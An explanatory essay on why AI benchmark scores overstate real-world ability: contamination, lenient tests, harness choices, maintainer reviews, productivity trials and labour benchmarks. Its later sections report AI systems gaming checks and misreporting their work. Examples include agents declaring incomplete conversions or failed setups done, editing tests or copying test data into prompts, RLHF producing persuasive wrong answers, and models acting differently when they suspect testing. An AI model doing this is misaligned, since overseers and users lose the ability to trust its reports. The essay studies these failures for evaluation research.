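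OpenAI used GPT-5 to try to elicit memorised details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's ID. This is convincing evidence that the models had been trained on some of the answers, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study of two older sets of coding problems. The study found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most like their training data and on those least like it. Some of that gap may exist because common problems are also easier.

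The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have had a commercial motive for retiring SWE-bench Verified, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals, especially open models, look better. But OpenAI also published the evidence against its own model.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Tests can also be too lenient. If they check only part of a requested feature, a model can pass with an incomplete fix, and its user will discover the missing part later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that this was the problem engineers chose most often when reviewing 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, while the review by AI agents found it in 4.1%.

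The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Engineers judged 34.1% of the benchmark's tasks to be broken, including 9.4% whose tests were too lenient. A model that passed every sound task and every task with lenient tests would score 75.3%. The top model must therefore have passed at least another 5% of the tasks, where the engineers found overly strict tests or poor instructions that should have defeated a competent programmer. It may have memorised the answers or guessed the missing details, or the engineers may have been too harsh.

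Scores can also overstate ability when a model exploits the tests. To detect this, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradict the instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail, so any pass means that it satisfied the tests at the expense of the task, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognises them. The higher a model scores on these altered tasks, the less its ordinary scores can be trusted. However, this design detects only one kind of shortcut, and a model that exploits contradictory tests might still solve the task properly when the tests and instructions agree.

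### Attempts, software and rivals

Even with sound tests and no contamination, a score depends on how the developer ran the test. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, a model always solves 50, never solves 25, and solves each of the other 25 in 30% of attempts. With one attempt per task, it will score 57.5% on average. If the developer allows eight attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them passes, the score rises to about 74%. Both figures are accurate, but the higher one is useful only to someone who can tell which of the eight attempts worked, and a programmer with a new bug has no hidden tests to check them against.

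The software around the model can matter even more. According to OpenAI's 2024 announcement, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench, with an early system for finding relevant code, and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. A chart could reverse the order of two companies' models by pairing one with the best software and the other with basic software. Buyers who use different software from the developer's may also get a different result.

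Marking rules have smaller effects, and they do not always favour the developer. Artificial Analysis at first rejected multiple-choice answers that Llama 4 had phrased as "The best answer is A". When it began to accept them, Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, rose from 36 to 43 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the larger Maverick rose from 49 to 50.

Developers also choose which rivals to include. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) called Scout the best multimodal model in its class and compared it with Gemma 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Mistral 3.1. Meta also claimed that Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, although the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of Maverick on the Arena.

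According to the same announcement, Scout could take in 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). On a Fiction.live test about the plots of long stories, reported by The Decoder, Scout scored 15.6% at 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The advertised figure is how much text the model can take in, but many readers would assume that the model could also use it well.

More recent launches have added benchmarks that nobody outside the company can run. Ganhotra points to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, which reported 73.1% on an internal coding test, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4. The announcement gave no results for other companies' models and didn't describe how OpenAI had built or checked the test. Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.7 also compared the model only with its predecessor on an internal coding test. Questions in a private test are less likely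 to leak into training data, but readers have to trust the company that designed the test, ran it and decided whether to publish the result.

Companies disclose some of these issues. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it noted beside the SWE-Bench Pro score that labs had seen evidence of memorisation, and Anthropic reported in footnotes that its own checks had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. Ganhotra objects that both companies still put the scores in their launch materials.

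### When the ranking is still right

Inflated scores can still put models in the right order. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) profiles the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drove progress despite their flaws. He attributes this largely to benchmarks being better at ranking models than at measuring their abilities.

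Suppose three models can solve 60%, 50% and 40% of a type of task, and leaked answers add 15 points to each score. The published scores of 75%, 65% and 55% are all too high, but the order and the differences between models are still correct. If the answers had leaked only to the second model, it would score 65% and wrongly take first place.

The best-known evidence for Hardt's view comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. In 2019, researchers at Berkeley collected new test images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Developers had been tuning models to the old images for years, and these models scored clearly lower on the new ones, but their ranking hardly changed.

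Whether this holds for chatbots depends on how evenly the inflation is spread. SWE-bench's faulty tests apply to every model, and OpenAI found memorised answers in models from all three companies it examined, so those problems may distort the ranking less than the scores. They can still change the order of models with similar scores near the top, because companies' training data differ and a few memorised tasks are enough to move a model up. Private testing on the Arena was much less even, since Meta tested 27 versions and some smaller firms tested one. Llama 4's ranking was itself misleading, because the model in second place wasn't the one Meta released.

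A correct ranking can help a company choose between two coding assistants, but it doesn't answer every question people bring to a benchmark. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees a score of 70% on SWE-bench Verified and reorganises a team, assuming the model can handle incoming bugs. The director needs to know how many bugs the model will actually fix, which a ranking doesn't show.

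## How much of a good score carries over to real work?

To find out how many bugs a model will fix in practice, someone has to judge the same work twice, once by the benchmark's rules and once by the standards of the job. Researchers have done this for bug fixes and freelance projects, and in both cases people rejected roughly half or more of the work that automatic marking had accepted.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

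SWE-bench Verified marks a bug fix by running tests on it. In open-source projects, the programmers who decide which changes to merge, called *maintainers*, also care whether a fix is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written fixes as they would in real life. The fixes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. All but 31 had passed the tests.

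The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them who had written each fix. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human fixes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score and divided the models' results by it.

On the adjusted scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, and the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points, which implies that the maintainers would have merged a little under 40% of those fixes, compared with 68% of the human ones.

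The 68% comes from a sample of 47, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's own margins don't include. The adjusted gap would be about 18 points if the true figure were 55% and about 30 if it were 81%, so it is large either way.

Maintainers rejected some fixes for poor code quality, such as wordiness or disregard for the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported bug, so the tests had been too lenient. Newer models tended to fail in less serious ways. Claude 4 Opus got hardly more fixes merged than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failed fixes passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Strictness about style doesn't explain the whole gap, because the models' scores were still only about half their test scores when METR counted any fix that a maintainer considered at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

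The comparison with people is uneven. The models had a single attempt, whereas programmers usually revise their work after a review, and the maintainers may have recognised some of the human fixes. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, so it doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study is more than a year old.

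METR found little sign of the overly strict tests that OpenAI had reported in the same benchmark. Maintainers reviewed the 31 fixes, across 27 tasks, that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix in only one task. Both findings may be right, because OpenAI had looked only at hard tasks, where overly strict tests should be most common.

### Did AI make developers faster?

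A model that often gets fixes wrong can still save time if its work is quick enough to check. Suppose a developer has 100 bugs that each take an hour to fix by hand. A model attempts all of them, and 60 of its fixes pass the tests, but only 30 are good enough to merge. The developer spends 25 minutes reviewing each fix and redoes the bad ones from scratch. Going by the test score, the work should take 82 hours (42 of review and 40 of fixing). It actually takes 112, more than the 100 it would take without AI. If each review took 10 minutes, the total would be 87 hours.

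METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, notes that the developers thought AI was speeding them up. As a measure of AI tools, the trial is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

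In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. The table shows how allowing AI changed the time a task took.

| Developers | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

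Both later results are consistent with no effect, and METR calls its new data unreliable. Many developers had started using AI agents that carry out whole tasks, and some declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without them. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One told METR they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

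Leaving out tasks like that can hide a large benefit. A developer might have ten tasks that take five hours each, with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI would cut the total from 70 hours to 52. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the trial will show no time saved.

METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and supports this view. It estimates a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Bowley warns against posts that present the follow-up as proof of an 18% gain, because that figure comes from ten people and has a wide margin of error.

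People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and estimated that it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Speed can rise more than value if people use the time saved on less important things. Looking back, respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when people in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about that trial.

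Counting output avoids relying on impressions, but the count is another proxy. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If research output were proportional to √(code × other work), for example, eight times the code and the same amount of other work would give about 2.8 times the research. Kwa concludes that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher produces. This conclusion assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

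### Grading whole paid jobs

Bug fixes in the SWE-bench Verified projects that METR studied were small, averaging about 17 lines of changes. The Remote Labor Index instead tests whether AI agents can complete entire freelance jobs, such as an animated advertisement or a floor plan. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark contains 240 real projects that in total took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000. Human judges compare each result with the one a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

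The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than eight months later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for that model, or about 99 of the 240 projects. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) dates this result to 9 November 2026 and compares it with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

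Some of the early rise may have come from better software around the models. The Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5 and the models tested alongside it a separate AI critic that sent work back for revision. It added the critic because agents tended to overrate their own work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual amount. Clients can use such software too, so the results are a fair measure of what an AI system can deliver, even if they aren't a clean comparison of models.

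Because human judging is expensive, the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human one. When it was tried on newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so it could help track progress, but its scores made these agents look two to three times as successful as they were.

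In one bathroom design project, for example, the client asked for realistic images of the redesigned room. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, and AI agents are still poor at using such programs. The AI judge was therefore weak at some of the same skills as the agents it was judging.

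Even an accurate score on the index doesn't measure the share of jobs that AI could take over. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but note that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelancer's job also includes finding clients and working out what they want.

The research group Epoch AI tried to include more of that surrounding work by testing models on its staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set the limit on the length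 of their responses too low, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Work that scores 65% may be less than two thirds done, because the missing third may contain the hardest parts and someone still has to find the mistakes. The average also leaves out a simple chart-making task, which Epoch removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Later models haven't passed the remaining tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that led Epoch's general index of AI ability, met the employee standard.

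### Work that benchmarks don't cover

Most kinds of work have no benchmark score to check. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with a US government list of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help train and test AI models, used a language model to match benchmark questions to tasks, and counted a task as covered if at least five questions matched it. By this standard, the benchmarks cover 924 tasks, or about 5%, and 208 occupations have at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

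The covered tasks are concentrated in certain jobs. Of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, 29 have a covered task, compared with 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Benchmarks test many of the tasks lawyers do but hardly any of those legal secretaries do, although AI could affect both jobs. *AI Agents for Human Work* similarly finds that benchmarks for AI agents focus on programming, while 92.4% of employment is in other fields.

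Poor coverage is a different problem from an inflated score. Suppose a job consists of ten equally important tasks, and a benchmark tests one of them. If a model scores 80% and can do that task 80% of the time, the score isn't inflated, but we still don't know how well the model does the other nine. There is a gap between presented and actual performance only if someone treats the 80% as a score for the whole job. Better marking and secret questions would make an inflated score more accurate, but only tests of the other tasks would improve coverage.

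The 90% figure therefore doesn't measure how much work AI can't do, and it is probably too high. Mercor included only 29 benchmarks, and it acknowledges that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is. It also left out benchmarks that the best models have mastered, so AI may already do some of the uncovered tasks well. Some of the hours counted are spent on physical work, which few of these benchmarks try to test.

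### Large gains despite the gap

AI can be very useful despite these shortfalls. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Supervised by one engineer, Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. That is nearly 50,000 lines a day, far more than anyone could translate by hand.

Anthropic relays a report from the payments company Stripe that Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team over two months by hand. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds that the newer model helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Anthropic sells the models and so has an interest in such stories, but there are several of them.

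Public records of everyday programming also show signs of large gains. Epoch AI examined contributions to the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed, that person's output would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours of work without AI. AI models estimated these times, which reflect the amount of work rather than its value.

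Moving a program to a new language suits AI particularly well, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do. An engineer can run both and compare the results instead of reading every line. Checking then takes little time relative to the work, as it did for the developer who needed only 10 minutes to review each fix. Epoch's research plans and graphics have no old version to compare with, so a person has to judge each one.

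### Inflated scores, unrealistic tests and inexperienced users

A model with a high score may disappoint its users because the score is inflated, because the test differs from their work, or because they haven't yet learned to use the model well, and each cause calls for a different response.

If a model's score is inflated, the model should do worse on new questions of the same kind. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, and Mercor has made an extended version with private tasks. The table shows how the same models did on both.

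| Model | Public version | Mercor's version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

All five models scored lower on the private tasks, which could mean that developers had tuned them to the public ones. But Mercor's tasks may simply be harder, which would also lower every score. The change in ranking suggests tuning more strongly, because Fable 5 came last on the public version and first on the private one, and a uniformly harder test wouldn't normally cause that. Either tuning had raised the other models' public scores more, or the new tasks happened to suit Fable 5.

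A test can also produce an accurate score but be too simple to represent real work. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that Mercor gave simplified accounting tasks to 12 junior accountants, who scored 37% on average. Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right, each in under ten minutes. This is good evidence that AI beats junior accountants at tasks that are already clearly defined. In a real firm, an accountant may first have to discover which records are missing or what the client meant. New questions of the same kind wouldn't test those skills, but a trial in a working office could.

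A model may also behave differently in tests than in real work if it can tell them apart. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that this model said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

If results are poor because of how people use the model, they should improve with practice even when the model stays the same. AI slowed METR's ten returning developers at first but later appeared to speed them up, while the new recruits gained little. Learning could explain this, but the tools had also improved, and the developers who came back may have been the ones who got on best with AI. A trial could separate these explanations by giving the same model to people with different amounts of experience and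 following them for several months.

Barton observes that AI has so far added little or nothing to productivity growth in US statistics, even though benchmark scores have risen sharply. Any of the three causes could contribute to this, and so could slow adoption, since even an excellent model can't raise productivity at a firm that hasn't started using it.

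## Do AI models learn to make their own work look better than it is?

People who give an AI model a long task often have little evidence of what it did except its own account. If that account is misleading, they will overrate the work even if the model's benchmark scores are accurate. Training could encourage misleading accounts, because an output can earn a high rating by being good or just by seeming good. Researchers still disagree about how often training teaches models to seem good, partly because the best-known experiment had serious flaws.

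### Answers that convinced more people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared how people judged answers from a model before and after RLHF. They used two small open models with about 7 billion parameters each, and two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle.

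Paid evaluators then judged whether each output was correct. They had three minutes to check an answer against the story and ten minutes to check a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such stories, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its puzzle.

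| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialised reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions can't explain the increase. With the specialised reward model, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

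The evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so they hadn't become lazier. Error rates rose for most evaluators (between 71% and 90%, depending on the task and reward), not just for a few who were easily fooled.

After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs became harder to read and passed simple tests more often. On one programming puzzle, the trained model's program passed every test that the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

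The problem came from what the reward measured. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the model got more answers right, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

### Stories the model couldn't read

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this study and found problems in its code, which they describe in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but during training the code cut each one off after 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the questions. In about 86% to 88% of cases, it judged that they didn't.

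The reward models scored each argument with access to only the question and the two possible answers, not the stories. Because they couldn't check whether an argument was right, the model could raise its score only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions.

They then fixed the version that used the Chatbot Arena reward model by replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, giving the full story to both the model and the reward model, and having the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. The reward model's score rose too, so in this case RLHF improved both how good the answers looked and how good they were.

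In a further run that helps explain the difference, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the reasoning, but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text had prevented the model from learning to answer correctly, but accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text alone therefore didn't reproduce the original problem in the newer model. This contradicts the summary of the ICLR Blogposts article, which attributes the original reward hacking "entirely" to the missing text. The researchers had too little computing power to find out whether the newer model or the reasoning had made the difference.

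They also didn't repeat the human study. The repaired model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured how convincing those wrong answers are. A model could become more accurate overall but more misleading when it is wrong, which would matter to anyone relying on a particular answer.

They also did not retrain the version with the specialised reward model or the programming version. The specialised reward model had the same blind spot, so its result is no more trustworthy. The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off roughly 30% of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The main weakness is that only ten students judged the programs, and the rise in their error rates is only just significant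 at the 5% level.

Wen and colleagues stand by their conclusion. They reply that people short of time can't check a long text either, so a reward model that doesn't see the story is a realistic stand-in for them. They also say that popular training software often cuts texts short. The first point has some merit, because raters often see only part of what a model did, as in Lang and colleagues' example of the agent that hides error messages. But a developer who wants correct answers has no reason to train a model on questions it can't answer. The paper also presented its methods as ordinary practice and mentioned neither limit. Its results are good evidence that training against a judge who can't check the facts produces persuasive mistakes, but much weaker evidence that standard RLHF does.

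### Ratings from users

Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk. They note that training on feedback from users, as opposed to paid raters, has already caused products to mislead people.

The best-known example of feedback going wrong in a product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the reward that had been keeping flattery in check. A/B tests suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

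This is stronger evidence than a laboratory study would give that the problem occurs in real products, but the cause is harder to identify because OpenAI had changed several things at once. The A/B tests also couldn't show whether users would later be glad they got the advice.

A customer who asks an AI shopping assistant whether a camera has a certain feature will usually rate the answer before the camera arrives, so a confident yes earns a good rating even if it is wrong. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues found that RLHF with such early ratings made assistants less truthful. To address this, they showed the rater a simulated outcome, such as the customer discovering that the feature is missing, before asking for a rating. Training on these later ratings served customers better, both in this setting and in tests on restaurant recommendations and advice about courses. Language models played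 the customers during training, so real buyers' ratings might have a different effect.

In related work, the same group measured how little a model's claims depend on what it treats as true. They took the correlation between the probability a model privately assigns to a statement and whether it asserts the statement, ignored the sign, and subtracted it from 1. A score close to 1 means the model's claims are unrelated to its beliefs, while a consistent liar scores close to 0 because its claims still depend on its beliefs. RLHF raised the score, which suggests that the models were becoming careless about the truth more than they were learning to state the opposite of what they believed.

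### Agents that report success

Someone who asks an AI agent for several days' worth of programming or research may never check most of it. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argues that agents often take advantage of this by making a task look well done, possibly instead of doing it well. Greenblatt calls this tendency *apparent-success-seeking*.

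In one of Greenblatt's examples, Claude Opus 4.5 had to convert a program to a different way of running tasks, so that users could interrupt it. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It didn't add the ability to interrupt the program, and it did no testing. The program's existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

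Another time, an agent ran a script to set up new computers. The script printed errors, but the agent reported that the job was done, and Greenblatt discovered the failure only after trying to use the machines. In a third case, several agents worked separately on raising a score, and one of them cheated. A model assigned to merge their methods described each one without clearly flagging the cheat, so Greenblatt wasted time tuning a combination that included it. When asked directly, the model immediately identified the cheating.

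Greenblatt tried several ways to stop agents from finishing early. One was a checklist the agent had to complete before exiting, which ended with a statement that it had done everything thoroughly. Sometimes the agent produced the statement without having done the work. It also cited time limits that didn't exist, or listed missing parts as future work. Having a second AI review the results helped, but misleading write-ups sometimes persuaded the reviewer. Greenblatt estimates that measures designed for particular problems solved about 80% of one and 50% of another.

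### Why training might reward silence

Greenblatt suspects that the cause is training on tasks that are hard to grade. Suppose a task has one difficult part, which the model gets right 60% of the time when it tries. The grader takes off a point for a visible failure or an omission, but notices only 20% of silent omissions. On average, the model then loses 0.4 points if it attempts the part, 0.2 if it silently skips it, and a full point if it skips it and says so. Training would therefore favour silent omission over an honest attempt, and an honest attempt over an admitted omission.

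If the grader noticed more than 40% of omissions, attempting the part would become the better choice. This fits Greenblatt's observation that the problem is worst on work that a program can't easily check. The explanation is still a guess, since Greenblatt inferred it from the models' behaviour and had no access to Anthropic's grading.

The account also rests mainly on one person's use of two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, along with impressions from other users. Greenblatt often runs agents for long periods without supervision, on tasks near the limit of their ability, and expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of this behaviour. Some users said that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less, though they found it less competent on loosely specified tasks. On certain kinds of task, Greenblatt saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time, but the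 essay gives no systematic counts.

Others have reported similar behaviour in different fields. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who used Claude to write a paper, found that it had adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. For a plot showing the uncertainty in a result, it dropped one source of uncertainty on the grounds that the effect was too large, then smoothed the curve. When Epoch AI tested GPT-6 Astra on its own research, the model presented failed runs as a key finding. These cases make it unlikely that Greenblatt's habits or tasks fully explain what he saw, but people also have more reason to write about an agent that misled them than about one that worked as intended.

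### A habit or a strategy?

One could accept that models behave as Greenblatt describes but object to the word "seeking". A model might have picked up habits that once earned reward and now appear whether or not they help, which is probably why a chatbot repeats the same tired phrase to every user. Or it might work out what will earn approval in each situation and adapt, as a model does when it searches for a hidden answer key, fails, and tries another way in.

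On this view, the overselling looks more like a habit than an attempt to please Greenblatt, because a model trying to please him would have changed its approach. He dislikes inflated reports, and Opus readily agrees that they are unwelcome, but it is very hard to make it stop writing them.

Greenblatt's own description is closer to this than the name suggests. The Redwood Research essay attributes most of the behaviour, which is probably not deliberate, to a jumble of motivations that did well in training rather than to a single coherent aim. Some of what Greenblatt saw still looks adaptive, because blocking one excuse for stopping early tended to bring out another. But a large enough set of habits could have the same effect, so this doesn't settle the question.

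GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on METR's tasks that METR couldn't give it a meaningful score, yet at least one frequent user never noticed it cheating in everyday work. The model may pursue reward when a task looks like a test and otherwise do what people ask. If so, test results would overstate how often it cheats in ordinary use. But the user could also have missed some cheating, particularly in work with no answer to check against.

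OpenAI has developed an experiment that could help separate the two explanations. Researchers train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that imply opposite things about what graders prefer. Both copies then do the same task. A model that pursues reward should change its behaviour to suit what it believes the grader prefers, while a fixed habit should look the same in both copies. Researchers could use the same method to test whether a model oversells its finished work more when it believes that graders like confident reports.

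The answer would affect how users should check an agent's work. Users can learn to look for a habit such as skipping tests, but if a model adapts to the checks it expects, adding a new check may just move the problem to something nobody is checking.

### Are the models "mostly aligned"?

People at AI companies often describe current models as well aligned, meaning roughly that the models try to do what users and developers want. In reply to Greenblatt, some point out that these models don't pursue harmful goals from one task to the next, don't plot to undermine their training or supervision, and generally admit mistakes when asked.

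Greenblatt agrees with much of this and reports no clear, obviously deliberate lies from Anthropic's models, so much of the disagreement is about how broadly to define "aligned". It makes little difference to the person who wanted the program converted that the model had no harmful goal, because the report still made the work look more complete than it was.

A related objection is that the models aren't capable enough to notice what they have missed. This probably explains some cases, and Greenblatt concedes that the two causes are often hard to tell apart. But it is a poor explanation for the computers that weren't set up properly, because the agent had seen the errors and could describe them when asked. In other cases, the question may prompt the model to check something it hadn't checked. Either way, asking an agent whether it completed every instruction is an easy way to catch some of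 these failures.

### Copying the test into the prompt

A small experiment measured one version of the problem. A developer was improving a spam filter that gave a language model a few labelled examples. Some test messages kept failing, so the developer asked an AI coding assistant to add new examples. The assistant copied in the failing test messages. The filter's score went up, and the developer discovered the copying only by reading the examples.

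The developer then gave four models a similar request, 20 times each. In it, the developer included the filter's instructions and all 20 test messages, said that the filter scored about 75%, and asked for about ten more varied examples, unlike the ones it already had. In a second message, the developer complained that some of the new examples looked identical to test messages and asked for replacements.

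| Model | Runs with copied test messages | Copying disclosed | Copied again after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 20 | 2 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Qwen3-coder | 15 of 20 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

The differences between models are too large to be chance, so copying isn't an inevitable result of current training. However, zero in 20 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. Sonnet 5 also wrote some examples that closely followed the pattern of test messages without repeating them. None of the four models was among the newest.

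The first round of copying could be a misunderstanding, since the request included the test messages and asked for a better score. In some runs, though, a model apologised, promised new examples and then supplied copied ones again, which is harder to excuse.

The developer proposes giving such tasks two scores, the one a user would normally look at and one that is harder to game. Suppose the filter gets 15 of the 20 test messages right, and the assistant copies the five failures into its instructions. The filter may then get all 20 right but still only 75% of new messages, a gap of 25 points. If the assistant had written useful new examples instead, both scores might have risen to 85%. The experiment counted copied messages but didn't run the improved filters on new ones, so it doesn't show how large the gap was.

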